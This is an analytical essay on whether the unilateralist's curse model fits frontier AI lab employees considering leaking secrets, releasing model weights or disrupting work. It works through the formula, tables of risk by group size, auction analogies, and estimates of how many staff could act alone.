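# Whether the unilateralist's curse model fits AI lab employees weighing drastic action

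## What the model says and which employee choices it covers

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take a harmful action too often when any member can take it alone and each acts on their own judgement. Suppose five engineers at a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models, all have access to a confidential file about the dangers of an unreleased system. One believes leaking it would do good because the public ought to know. The other four have read the same pages and believe a leak would do harm, perhaps by helping a less careful competitor. None of them is after money or revenge. The file still gets out, because the other four cannot undo the leak.

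Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) named this problem in an Oxford working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*. The journal version is Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Their cases include scientists who have accidentally made an airborne strain of HIV and must decide whether to publish, and a sports team trying to keep a surprise party from its coach. None of the cases involves employees of AI companies. In a reply, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepted the argument but thought institutions already contain the problem in most of life. He expected it to matter most for rare disasters, under-regulated fields and new technologies, and he thought future AI would combine all three. Whether the model fits the people who build such systems depends on a few assumptions, which are easiest to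 see in the mathematics.

### The formula

In the model, N people could each carry out the action alone. The action's true value, V*, is its effect on the common good. V* may be positive or negative, and none of them knows it. Bostrom and colleagues deliberately leave "common good" loosely defined. It depends partly on everyone's wellbeing, but it may also depend on how that wellbeing is distributed and on things other than wellbeing. Each person forms an estimate equal to V* plus an error d. The errors are independent, meaning that one person's error gives no information about anyone else's. Each person is a naive agent, someone who acts whenever their own estimate is positive.

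Write F(x) for the chance that an error is no larger than x. A harmful action has a negative V*, and a person takes it by mistake only if V* + d comes out above zero, which requires an error larger than −V*. The chance that a given person's error stays at or below that mark is F(−V*). The group avoids the harm only if all N errors stay there, and because the errors are independent, the chance of that is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. What remains is the chance that at least one person wrongly acts:

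P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

In the worked examples, the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so V* = −1 means the action's harm is about as large as one person's ordinary misjudgement. F(1) is 0.841, so a person deciding alone wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.841^4, or 49.9%, slightly below the 50% that Bostrom and colleagues say it passes. With five it is 58%. The five engineers are therefore more likely than not to produce a leak, although each of them alone would judge correctly about 84% of the time.

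The size of the harm matters as well as the headcount:

| True value V* | One person | Two people | Four people | Five people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 30.9% | 52.2% | 77.1% | 84.2% |
| −1 | 15.9% | 29.2% | 49.9% | 57.8% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 8.8% | 10.9% |

A small group seldom takes an action that is plainly terrible. It is more likely to take one that is moderately bad, because a decent person could honestly misjudge it. In groups larger than five, the chance that someone acts is higher in every row, and with thousands of people even the chance in the bottom row is no longer low enough to be reassuring.

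The group rarely misses a good action. If V* = +1, each person still misjudges the action 16% of the time, but the group misses out only if everyone does, which for five people happens about once in 10,000 cases. One overly cautious member therefore does almost no harm, because any of the others can still act, whereas one overly bold member is enough to cause the full harm of a bad action. If half of the opportunities employees face are worth +1 and half are worth −1, one person deciding alone produces an average gain of 0.34 per opportunity. Adding four equally competent and well-meaning people who can each act lowers that gain to 0.21.

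### Honest errors are enough

The model does not require bad motives or bias. Errors average zero, and each person is as likely to undervalue the leak as to overvalue it. But when any one member can act alone, the highest estimate determines whether the leak happens, and the highest of several unbiased estimates is usually too high. With five people and errors of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is on average 1.16 above the true value. The most optimistic of the five will therefore, on average, value an action worth −1 at about +0.16.

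Bostrom and colleagues compare this with Condorcet's jury theorem, the eighteenth-century result behind much of the case for majority voting. The theorem says that if people are right more often than not and err independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. If the same five engineers voted with V* = −1, a majority would favour the leak only if at least three of them were wrong at once, and the chance of that is about 3%.

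Selfishness and bias can also lead employees to do harm, and Bostrom and colleagues treat them as separate sources of error in the notes to the working paper. A self-interested employee may do harm because what suits them differs from what is good for everyone. An optimistic employee may overrate leaks in general, which is dangerous even if no one else is able to leak. The curse would remain even if employees had neither fault. Shared pessimism about leaks could offset it up to a point, but as long as large errors remain possible, adding people still raises the chance that someone goes ahead.

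### The same structure in auctions

Economists had long known this pattern as the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) traces it to three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971. Several companies bid for the right to drill on the same tract. The oil has a common value, meaning it is worth roughly the same to whichever company pumps it, but each company has to estimate that value. Some geologists guess high and others low, so even if the guesses are right on average, the tract tends to go to a company whose geologists guessed too high. *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?* (Thaler and Imas, 2025) gives the engineers' central insight as the fact that the auctions a company wins are not a random sample of the bids it makes. Similarly, the leaks that happen are a poor sample of the leaks people have considered.

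The experiments that Thaler reviews illustrate the point about bias. Bazerman and Samuelson ran 48 auctions among business students in Boston, each for a jar of coins or small objects worth $8. The students' mean estimate was only $5.13, but the mean winning bid was $10.01, a loss of about two dollars. Kagel and Levin varied the number of bidders. Groups of three to five made about 65% of the profit that theory predicts for rational bidders, while groups of six or seven lost 88 cents an auction where theory predicted a profit of $4.68. These bidders bid more aggressively when they had more rivals, although rational bidders would have become more cautious. Dyer, Kagel and Levin then tested managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts as part of their job, and found that they did no better than the students.

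It is less certain how far this evidence applies to leaks. Bidders compete, and the pressure to outbid rivals may explain some of their boldness, whereas an employee who wants the best for everyone has no reason to be first. On the other hand, a bidder who overpays bears the loss and learns of it when the wells come up dry, while a mistaken leak mostly harms other people, and the person responsible may never find out it was a mistake.

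Auction theory also distinguishes between common and private values, which matters for employees. *The quest for the perfect auction* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) gives an example of each. A raw diamond has a common value, as the oil does, because every dealer wants it for what the cut stones will fetch. A charity dinner with a celebrity has a private value, because its worth to one bidder doesn't depend on its worth to another. Private values differ between people even when nobody is mistaken. A winner's curse requires bidders to misjudge a common value, so the winner of the dinner may pay more than anyone else would and still have no cause for regret.

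### What has to be true for the formula to apply

The calculation for the five engineers rests on five assumptions, each of which does identifiable work in the formula.

1. Several people are able to act. N counts only those who could each carry out the action alone, which is usually fewer than the company's staff. With N = 1 there is no curse, only the ordinary risk that one person is wrong.
2. Their errors are independent. This is what permits multiplying F(−V*) by itself N times. Colleagues who read the same internal documents and argue over the same lunch table may well be wrong together.
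3. They share the same values. V* is a single number for the whole group, and every disagreement about it is a disagreement about facts. If one engineer simply cares more about openness and another more about national security, the gap between their estimates is no longer error.
4. One act is sufficient, and its value does not depend on who performs it. The first leak does all the good or harm there is to do, and it does the same amount whether it comes from a senior scientist or a contractor.
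5. Decisions are naive. Each person acts on their own estimate and draws no conclusion from the fact that colleagues with the same access have held back.

The formula describes agents who make no allowance for their situation, which people tend to forget. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* criticizes the tendency in informal discussion to treat the curse as a flaw in agents of any kind. Bostrom and colleagues themselves show that sufficiently rational agents can manage the curse without talking to each other.

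### Three kinds of drastic action

Drastic action by a frontier lab employee means disclosing secrets without authorisation, releasing model weights, or disrupting the company's work, in the belief that this serves the common good.

The clause about motive excludes many of the cases that worry security teams. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists financial pressure, foreign recruitment and ideological motivation together as ways an insider may come to steal a company's research. Grouping them makes sense for security teams, since the loss is the same. The agenda also cites the conviction of a former Google engineer for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Such a thief is not estimating V*, and the model does not predict how often such people act. It does cover ideologically motivated insiders, provided their ideology is a view about what is good for everyone.

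*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) offers some evidence on whether enough employees act for the common good to be worth modelling. Beri and Baker drew 30 whistleblowers at random from public lists of notable cases dating from 1978 to 2020. At least 87% had apparently moral reasons for coming forward, though often not only moral ones, and money played a part in 27% of cases. The sample is small, leans towards famous cases, and includes only people whose reports succeeded. Whistleblowers also have an incentive to describe themselves as selfless, which Beri and Baker tried to correct for by comparing several accounts of each case. The study is decent evidence that employees take personal risks for what they see as the common good, but weaker evidence of how many do, since the people who stayed quiet are mostly missing.

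Disclosing information is the kind of action closest to the original paper's examples. Bostrom and colleagues mention the documents that WikiLeaks and Edward Snowden made public, which could be published once one outlet decided that the public interest outweighed the risk. They also describe how the staff of *The Progressive*, a magazine, worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it in 1979. Until then, only four governments are thought to have held the secret, and each had chosen to keep it. At an AI company, the information might be evidence about a danger or a technical method that makes models more capable. These have very different effects, so an employee could reasonably think one worth leaking and the other not.

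Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Once weights are public, people can copy, alter and share them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that a developer who chooses to release weights can then neither withdraw access nor monitor use. The same would be true after an unauthorised release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The unilateralist's curse model's claims about this kind of action are therefore untested, and a few years without a confirmed public case are compatible with a wide range of underlying risks.

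Disruption covers deliberate interference with the company's work, such as the training of a model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) relays one press account of an intern who allegedly sabotaged a training run. Details are scarce and the account gives no sign of a public-spirited motive, so the case shows only that a junior person may be able to sabotage a run. The formula also applies to disruption, although the employee is stopping something instead of starting it. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling, where any one person can stop something that the others want to proceed. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed, so if V* stands for the value of stopping the work, the formula gives the chance that someone wrongly stops it.

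The three actions differ in how permanent they are. A company can often repair disrupted work, though this uses resources, but it cannot take back a published secret or a released set of weights. The curse is stronger for irreversible actions, though Bostrom and colleagues note that a milder version remains when people can undo the damage, because undoing it uses resources and the harm may occur before anyone notices.

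### Resigning, speaking out and reporting

Employees who think their company is doing wrong have other options, and most of these fall outside the model.

An employee who resigns takes away one person's labour and perhaps sends a signal. The strength of that signal depends heavily on who resigns and how many follow, so the assumption that one person's act is enough fails. It also fails for speaking publicly without disclosing secrets. A researcher who tells a newspaper that her former employer is reckless adds one opinion to an argument, and colleagues who disagree can answer her, which the four engineers in the leaked file case could not do.

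Reporting through legal channels is the harder case, because a report may contain the same secrets as a leak, but its recipient decides what happens next. Armstrong draws a parallel with drug discovery, where a researcher who finds a promising but possibly harmful molecule should almost certainly pass it on, because many later stages exist to catch the harm. Reporting is similar if the recipient exercises real judgement. Suppose any of the five engineers will report if their own estimate is positive, and a regulator then makes one independent estimate, no better than theirs, and publishes only if it is also positive. For V* = −1, the chance of wrongful publication drops from 58% to about 9%, which is lower than for one engineer deciding alone. For V* = +1, the information still comes out about 84% of the time. That is a real loss compared with near-certainty without the regulator, and it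 would be larger if the regulator were timid or captured.

The law partly determines where this line falls. According to LawAI's analysis, the proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect disclosures about substantial and specific dangers to public safety even if the employer had broken no law. A disclosure that meets the bill's terms would count as reporting. Companies also draw their own lines. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes OpenAI's published whistleblowing policy and a forthcoming one from Anthropic, and says executives are right to fear that staff might release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing.

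In practice one person may move from one side of the line to the other. Half of the first reports in Beri and Baker's sample went to someone inside the organisation, but more than 80% of the last reports went outside it. Outside reports can be lawful, so these figures don't show how many people turned to leaking. They do suggest that employees weighing drastic action have often already tried a quieter route and think it failed.

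### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity: people able to act alone should lower their likelihood of doing so by enough to remove the group's bias. The principle addresses only people who are moved by the common good, and it leaves room for some lone action. Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as an awkward case for it. One way to size the adjustment is to bring the group's error rate back to that of a single decision-maker. With V* = −1 and five engineers, each would have to cut their chance of leaking from 16% to 3.4%. No real employee could do this calculation exactly, because V* is unknown by definition and an engineer looking at a confidential file may have only a vague idea of how many other people can open it.

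## How many employees are able to act

An engineer with a confidential file would struggle to say how many colleagues could leak it, and knowing the size of her company would not help much, because N, the number of people able to act, depends on the action. At one company, several thousand people might be able to repeat what the chief executive told an all-staff meeting, forty might be able to describe an unpublished training method, and six might be able to copy the weights of the newest model. The engineer could be one of the forty without being one of the six.

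### Who counts

Four groups are easy to confuse, each a subset of the one before: a company's staff, the staff with access to the thing in question, those with access who could complete the act without help, and those who would ever consider doing it. The formula should count the people who could complete the act alone, because the restraint of someone who could not act makes no difference.

Counting the whole staff instead of only those able to act can greatly overstate the risk. Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to the registration statement cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Suppose only five of them can open a file, and leaking it has a true value of −3, which is harmful enough that one person would mistake the leak for beneficial only about once in 740 cases. The chance that at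 least one of the five would wrongly leak it is 0.7%. Entering 5,300 in the formula instead gives 99.9%.

Counting everyone with access also overstates the number of employees able to act, though by less, because some of them can't carry out the action alone. A researcher may run a model every day through software that doesn't let her copy it. She may know only one part of a method and be unable to use it without the rest, or the company may require a colleague's approval for the last step.

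The people who would ever consider the action are harder to count, because employees can have different reasons for never considering a leak. An employee may not know that the file exists, in which case she has no estimate of the value of leaking it and doesn't count toward N until she finds out. Or she may believe that breaking a confidentiality agreement is wrong whatever the benefit, or be too afraid of prosecution to do it. Then her restraint doesn't depend on V*, and the formula's 16% chance of acting doesn't apply to her. If two of the five engineers from the earlier example would never consider a leak, the effective N is three, and the chance of a wrongful leak at V* = −1 falls from 58% to about 40%.

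But she may also have dismissed the idea because she thinks a leak would do harm. In that case she should still be counted, because the formula already includes her among the 84% who judge correctly. Leaving out everyone who judged against the leak would leave only the people whose errors were large. This mistake is easy to make after a leak, when investigators may find that only one person seriously considered leaking and conclude that N was one and the curse played no part. If four others could have leaked the same file but decided it would do harm, N was five.

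The formula's N should exclude employees who would refuse to act under any circumstances, but they are hard to count, so the number able to act is best treated as an upper limit on N.

### Secrets

For some information, N is close to the entire workforce. In a Reuters report carried by NDTV in November 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone there with access to its code could also see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work, because the company stored most of its code in a single repository. In the past, OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, where some employees feared a motivated person could find crucial information.

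OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither all of its code nor its model weights. OpenAI and one of the sources also said that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. Both accounts could be true if anyone with code access could read a large body of technical detail, but not some unknown share of the most valuable material. NDTV doesn't report how many people have code access, but it is hard to imagine fewer than several hundred at a company whose main product is software.

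In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, then its leading model. OpenAI said that the hacker had reached only Slack channels available to the whole company. If both statements are accurate, every employee could read some details of GPT-4.

An employee also has to find and understand a secret before she can disclose it. OpenAI's repository was dense and complicated, which NDTV notes may have deterred some would-be attackers, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. They can also help a well-meaning employee, who may always have had permission to read a project's code without knowing where to look or what it meant. N, the number of employees able to disclose a secret, can therefore rise even if the company hires nobody and changes no permissions.

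The obvious remedy is to divide up knowledge. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how a company could protect the techniques and design know-how that improve its models. This know-how is scattered through code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so a company can't lock it in one place. The paper treats compartmentalisation (separating information, staff and systems) as the central principle of protection, partly because separating them leaves fewer people with complete knowledge.

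How far compartmentalisation lowers N depends on the secret. If a hundred people each know one step of a method that works only as a whole, perhaps five project leaders know enough to disclose it. Evidence of danger is seldom split up this way. A single alarming test result may be worth disclosing by itself, and everyone who saw it counts towards N. Compartmentalisation is therefore probably better at preventing employees from leaking a valuable technique than from revealing that a model behaved dangerously in testing.

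Companies also have reasons to share information widely, which keeps N high. According to NDTV, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to maintain a fairly open research culture, both to attract employees and because open discussion can lead to breakthroughs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting know-how against the most capable states would reshape how a company operates, with limits on researchers' travel and communication. They think this would disrupt daily work more than protecting weights would, because the restrictions would have to cover conversations and documents as well as servers.

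### Model weights

Far fewer people need to be able to copy weights, because a company can keep them on a few central servers. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts about protecting weights, including eight senior information security staff from frontier AI companies. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless companies aggressively cut the number of people with authorised access, for example to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Their disagreement suggests that in 2024 at least some companies gave access to more than a few dozen people, though the number could have been in the tens or the hundreds.

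Much of this disagreement is about who has access to the weights, but N depends on how many employees could release a copy. RAND notes that most uses of weights don't require free read access, and that companies could have staff work through interfaces designed to resist copying. Two hundred researchers might then keep using a model that only a handful could release. RAND's benchmarks have five security levels. Insiders first appear among the threats at level three, and RAND describes them as one of the biggest risks remaining at level two.

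The same research shows that N can differ between two secrets about a single model. Many more people need to know a model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, than need its weights, because researchers use the architecture to improve the model and engineers use it to make the model run efficiently. The architecture is also small enough for an engineer to memorize. N is therefore larger for disclosing the architecture than for releasing the weights.

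In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety and security commitments, Anthropic divided insider risk into "basic" and "sophisticated" according to access to systems that process model weights. Basic risk came from insiders without that access, and sophisticated risk from those who had it persistently or could request it for a limited time. Under the security standard then called ASL-3, Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insider risk but left sophisticated insiders out of scope.

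Almost everyone able to release weights alone would have belonged to the category that Anthropic left out of its commitment. The commitment could still keep N low by preventing other staff from gaining that ability, but Anthropic promised little about the people who already had it. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so this wording is evidence of how the company saw the problem in 2025 and may not match its current rules.

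### Disruption

To disrupt a project, an employee has to be able to change or interrupt something, not just read it. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI employees often modified internal tools for their own work, including the isolated environments in which researchers test new models, and that the company did not always test those changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now conducts regular security reviews of its internal tools. The sources in NDTV's account were worried about outside attackers and didn't estimate how many employees could make such changes, but their description suggests that the ability to alter shared tools was fairly common.

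An employee who can alter a tool can't necessarily stop a major project. If colleagues notice the change and fix it by the afternoon, she has inconvenienced them but has not stopped the project, which is the action whose value she was trying to judge. So N depends on how much disruption the action requires. Hundreds of people at a large company could plausibly delay a team by a day. Far fewer could set back the training of a frontier model by months, and the TrojAI report's second-hand account of an intern who allegedly sabotaged a training run is too limited to show how many.

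### People missing from the access list

A company that wanted to know N might start with its list of permissions. The list would miss some people.

In October 2026 US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, with using or attempting to use an electronic device to intercept conversations. They allege that he hid a recorder in an executive conference room. He was not authorised to enter the room or attend meetings there, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. They also say he used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors also claim that a member of the Saudi royal family was encouraging him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug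 in office*.

The allegations are unproven and include no safety motive, so the case is not evidence of how often employees act for the common good. It is relevant here only for what it suggests about access. If the prosecutors are right, an engineer came close to obtaining executives' private discussions, even though no permission list would have shown that he could reach them. OpenAI says it knows of no sign that he accessed its source code, customer data or weights without permission, according to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*. An employee may be able to obtain one kind of secret but not another.

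Some of the missing people don't work for the company. In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into ChatGPT accounts belonging to OpenAI employees and reached some internal systems, including the shared code repository. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* describes independent researchers who found bugs that let them view employees' internal communications. These researchers told OpenAI about the flaws. Until the company dealt with them, each researcher might have been able to disclose something confidential. One who cared about the common good would have faced much the same decision as an employee.

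OpenAI has since announced another internal security effort and larger rewards for people who report flaws, in a post of 3 November 2026 that appears in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). Fixing flaws removes outsiders from N, but N still includes employees who can read the material as part of their jobs. OpenAI does not mention reducing their number in the post.

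Contractors and the cloud company staff who run a lab's models can hold the same permissions as employees without appearing in the lab's headcount, so the headcount is not a strict upper limit on N. In October 2023 OpenAI stated that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models to anyone outside the company except Microsoft, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. That statement is three years old, but it shows that a partner can hold a copy of the weights. N then includes any of the partner's staff who could release that copy alone. Most people who work in a data centre couldn't do that, and the lab may have no good way of counting those who could.

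Citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. This seems to conflict with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found no confirmed public case of theft. The difference may be a matter of definition, since someone who passes on a copy that a company gave them has leaked the weights without necessarily stealing them.

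Employees normally lose the ability to release weights or disrupt work when they leave, but they can still disclose what they remember. Suppose 100 employees know a secret, and each year 20 of them leave and the company briefs 20 replacements. After three years, 160 people could disclose it, although the team is still the same size.

Technical secrets lose value over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, the methods an engineer knew when she left two years ago would need about eight times as much computing power as today's. Knowledge that a company once concealed a danger doesn't go out of date like this, so former staff probably matter more for that kind of disclosure than for leaks of technical secrets.

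### Rough sizes

These accounts support only order-of-magnitude estimates for a large frontier lab:

| Action | Who counts | Rough N |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing something the company told all staff | Current staff, and former staff who remember it | Thousands |
| Disclosing a method that is readable in shared code | People with code access who could find and understand it | Hundreds, perhaps thousands |
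| Disclosing results from a restricted project | Project members, their managers and anyone briefed | Tens |
| Releasing model weights | People who could make and release a usable copy without a second person | Tens, perhaps low hundreds |
| Disrupting a major project for months | People whose changes colleagues could not quickly undo | Tens |

Only the top row is based on a headcount. The other figures are inferences from how people describe access, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of ten. The figure for weights is especially uncertain. OpenAI named the organisations that held its weights in a 2023 statement and mentioned strict controls in a recent reply to Reuters, but did not say in either how many people had access. If nobody at a lab can copy weights without a colleague's approval, N for a lone release is zero.

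N can also grow at very different speeds in different rows. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so its staff grew more than fivefold in 21 months. N for information shared with all staff grew at least as fast, but N for the model weights may hardly have changed, because new salespeople and lawyers don't need to copy a model.

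## How the risk grows as access spreads

If five times as many people are able to act, the risk of a harmful leak can rise almost fivefold or barely change, depending on how harmful the leak would be. The table below applies the formula to larger groups, still assuming that errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each figure is the chance that at least one person wrongly acts.

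| True value V* | One person | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 82% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 21% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| −3 | 0.13% | 1.3% | 13% | 74% | 99.9% |
| −4 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% | 15% |
| −5 | 0.00003% | 0.0003% | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.14% |

An employee deciding alone would wrongly take an action worth −3 about once in 740 cases. If 1,000 people have the same access and each judges as well as she does, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 74%.

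### Why the growth levels off

The average number of people who would favour the action by mistake, m, is N times one person's chance of wrongly acting. When each person's chance is small, the chance that somebody acts is very close to 1 − e^(−m), where e is about 2.718.

While m is well below 1, risk rises almost in proportion to N. For an action worth −3, a group of 100 is 94 times as likely as one person to go wrong. The growth slows as m approaches 1, because many of the people who overrate the action are then duplicating someone else's mistake. For this action, m reaches 1 at about 740 people. At about 2,200 people, m reaches 3 and the risk is 95%, so further hiring adds little risk.

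How much a company gains by restricting access depends on how harmful the action is. Cutting the number of people able to act from 5,000 to 2,500 reduces the risk from 15% to 8% for an action worth −4, but only from 99.9% to 97% for one worth −3. To keep the risk below 10%, a company could give about 3,300 people access if the action is worth −4, about 78 if it is worth −3, and only four if it is worth −2. Moderate restrictions therefore do little to prevent moderately harmful leaks, because keeping that risk low requires limiting access to a very small group.

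Wider access brings almost no benefit, because in a group of five, someone already takes nearly every action worth +1. Suppose the true values of the opportunities employees meet follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, as Bostrom and colleagues assume in one of their examples. Someone who always knew the true value would gain 0.40 per opportunity on average. One naive agent gains 0.28, a group of 100 gains 0.025, and a group of 5,000 gains less than 0.001. The largest group gains so little because it takes nearly every opportunity, good or bad, so its gains and losses almost cancel.

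The gains and losses cancel only because that example has as many good opportunities as bad ones. If the average opportunity were worth −1, with the same spread, one naive agent would lose 0.02 per opportunity, and a group of 5,000 would together lose about 0.98.

### How harmful an action can be and still happen

The formula also gives how harmful an action can be and still have a 50% chance of happening. With five people, the action's value is −1.1. With 100 people it is −2.5, with 1,000 it is −3.2, and with 5,000 it is −3.6. Increasing the number of people a thousandfold, from five to 5,000, only roughly triples the harm.

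The range widens slowly because large errors are rare in a normal distribution. One person is 43 times less likely to make the error needed to take an action worth −4 than one worth −3, so it takes about 43 times as many people to produce the same risk. Going from −4 to −5 takes another 110 times as many.

The boundary also becomes sharper in large groups. Among 5,000 people, an action worth −3.3 has a 90% chance of happening and one worth −4.1 has a 10% chance. If the model is right, a company of that size should expect somebody to take almost any action worth more than −3.3, given the opportunity, but seldom one worth less than −4.1.

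These values are in units of a typical person's error, so the real harm they represent depends on how well people judge. If better information halved everyone's typical error, the worst action that someone among 5,000 people would have an even chance of taking would do half as much harm. Restricting access would achieve the same result only if it cut the group to about 20. Against very harmful actions, helping employees judge more accurately could therefore reduce the risk more than a large cut in access.

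General caution also lowers the risk, but adding people can raise it again. If everyone undervalues leaks by 1, a leak worth −1 has an even chance of happening when about 30 people could make it, compared with four people without that caution. With 100 people, the chance is 90%. Bostrom and colleagues prove a more general result in a note to the working paper. They show that as N grows, the risk of a harmful action approaches certainty unless errors have an upper limit and even the largest possible error couldn't make the action look good.

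### What happens if large errors are more common

The reassuring result in the table's bottom row depends heavily on the assumption that errors are normally distributed. The next table compares three distributions with the same mean and standard deviation. In the bounded one, errors are spread evenly between −1.73 and +1.73. The heavy-tailed one is a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, in which most errors are small but a few are very large. The table shows the values at which a harmful action has an even chance of happening.

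| People able to act | Bounded errors | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.3 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| 100 | −1.7 | −2.5 | −3.0 |
| 1,000 | −1.7 | −3.2 | −6.7 |
| 5,000 | −1.7 | −3.6 | −11.5 |

With bounded errors, access could spread to the whole world without anyone mistaking an action worth −2 for a good one. With heavy-tailed errors, the range of harmful actions that someone is likely to mistake for good ones grows roughly with the cube root of the number of people with access, so an eightfold increase in access doubles it. Heavy tails make a small group less prone to mild mistakes, because more of its members' errors are close to zero, but they make a large group more likely to mistake a terrible action for a good one. If 5,000 people consider an action worth −5, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 0.14% with normal errors and over 99.9% with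 heavy-tailed ones.

Experience with ordinary decisions would tell us little about which error distribution is right. One person wrongly takes an action worth −2 in 2.3% of cases if errors are normal and in 2.0% if they are heavy-tailed. Telling those rates apart would take thousands of comparable decisions whose true value someone later established, and nobody is likely to have such a record for leaks.

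Errors in employees' estimates may have heavy tails, because an employee may have to multiply several guesses to value a leak, such as how likely a rival is to use the secret, how much faster the rival would then move, and how much damage would follow. If she is wrong by a factor of ten in two of them, the product can be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The introduction of rabbits to Australia, an example from Bostrom and colleagues, looks like an error of this kind. Many people could have introduced rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, but there were almost none in the wild until 1859, when the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

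However, misjudging the size of an action's effect does no harm in this model if the employee is right about whether the action is good or bad overall. An employee who thinks releasing model weights would kill a thousand people, when it would really kill a million, still doesn't release them. Heavy-tailed errors matter only if some people enormously overestimate the value of acting. That seems quite possible in a company of thousands, particularly where people disagree about whether advanced AI will save the world or end it. The claim that very large groups remain safe from very harmful actions therefore deserves much less confidence than the claim that they are prone to moderately harmful ones.

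### Theft, carelessness and malice

Wider access also means more people who might sell a file, lose a laptop or fall for a fraudulent email. If each of 1,000 employees has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing control of a secret in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 9.5%. The arithmetic is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, but the cause differs because a thief may not care whether releasing the secret does good, and a careless employee doesn't decide to release it.

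The cause of leaks matters when a company chooses a remedy. If 1,000 employees with independent errors could pool their estimates and act on the average, the typical error would fall from 1 to about 0.03, and honest mistakes about seriously harmful leaks would almost disappear. Pooling would not prevent theft or lost laptops. Tighter access controls reduce both kinds of risk, so a fall in leaks after a company introduces them is poor evidence that the curse was the main problem.

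Whether honest misjudgement or theft and carelessness is the larger risk depends on the action's value and on how errors are distributed. For an action worth −3, there is a 74% chance that at least one of 1,000 people will take it through honest misjudgement, far above the 9.5% in the example. For an action worth −5, that chance is only 0.03% if errors are normally distributed, and the company should worry mainly about theft and carelessness. If errors have heavy tails, the chance is 80%, and misjudgement is again the larger risk.

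The two risks also behave differently over time. An employee can lose a laptop in any year, but if she has decided that a leak would do harm, she doesn't form a new opinion every year. The formula covers one judgement per person. If every year all 1,000 employees reconsidered the action worth −3, with completely new errors each time, the risk over three years would be 98%. If nobody changed their mind, it would stay at 74%, and most of that risk would come soon after they learned the secret. Real people presumably fall in between, reconsidering when they learn something new.

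### How often people expose secrets

None of the percentages so far comes from observing people who hold secrets. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used three American scandals that insiders revealed to try to estimate the yearly chance that any one participant exposes a secret, deliberately or by accident. He wanted to know whether thousands of people could hide something like a faked moon landing.

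| Case | People | Years until exposure | Yearly chance per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 1 in 244,000 |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 1 in 238,000 |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 1 in 4,100 |

To get these rates, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out, and worked backwards. He deliberately chose large values for the number of people and years, which makes the rates low. Even at the lowest rate, he calculated that at most 2,521 people could keep a secret for five years with a risk of exposure below 5%.

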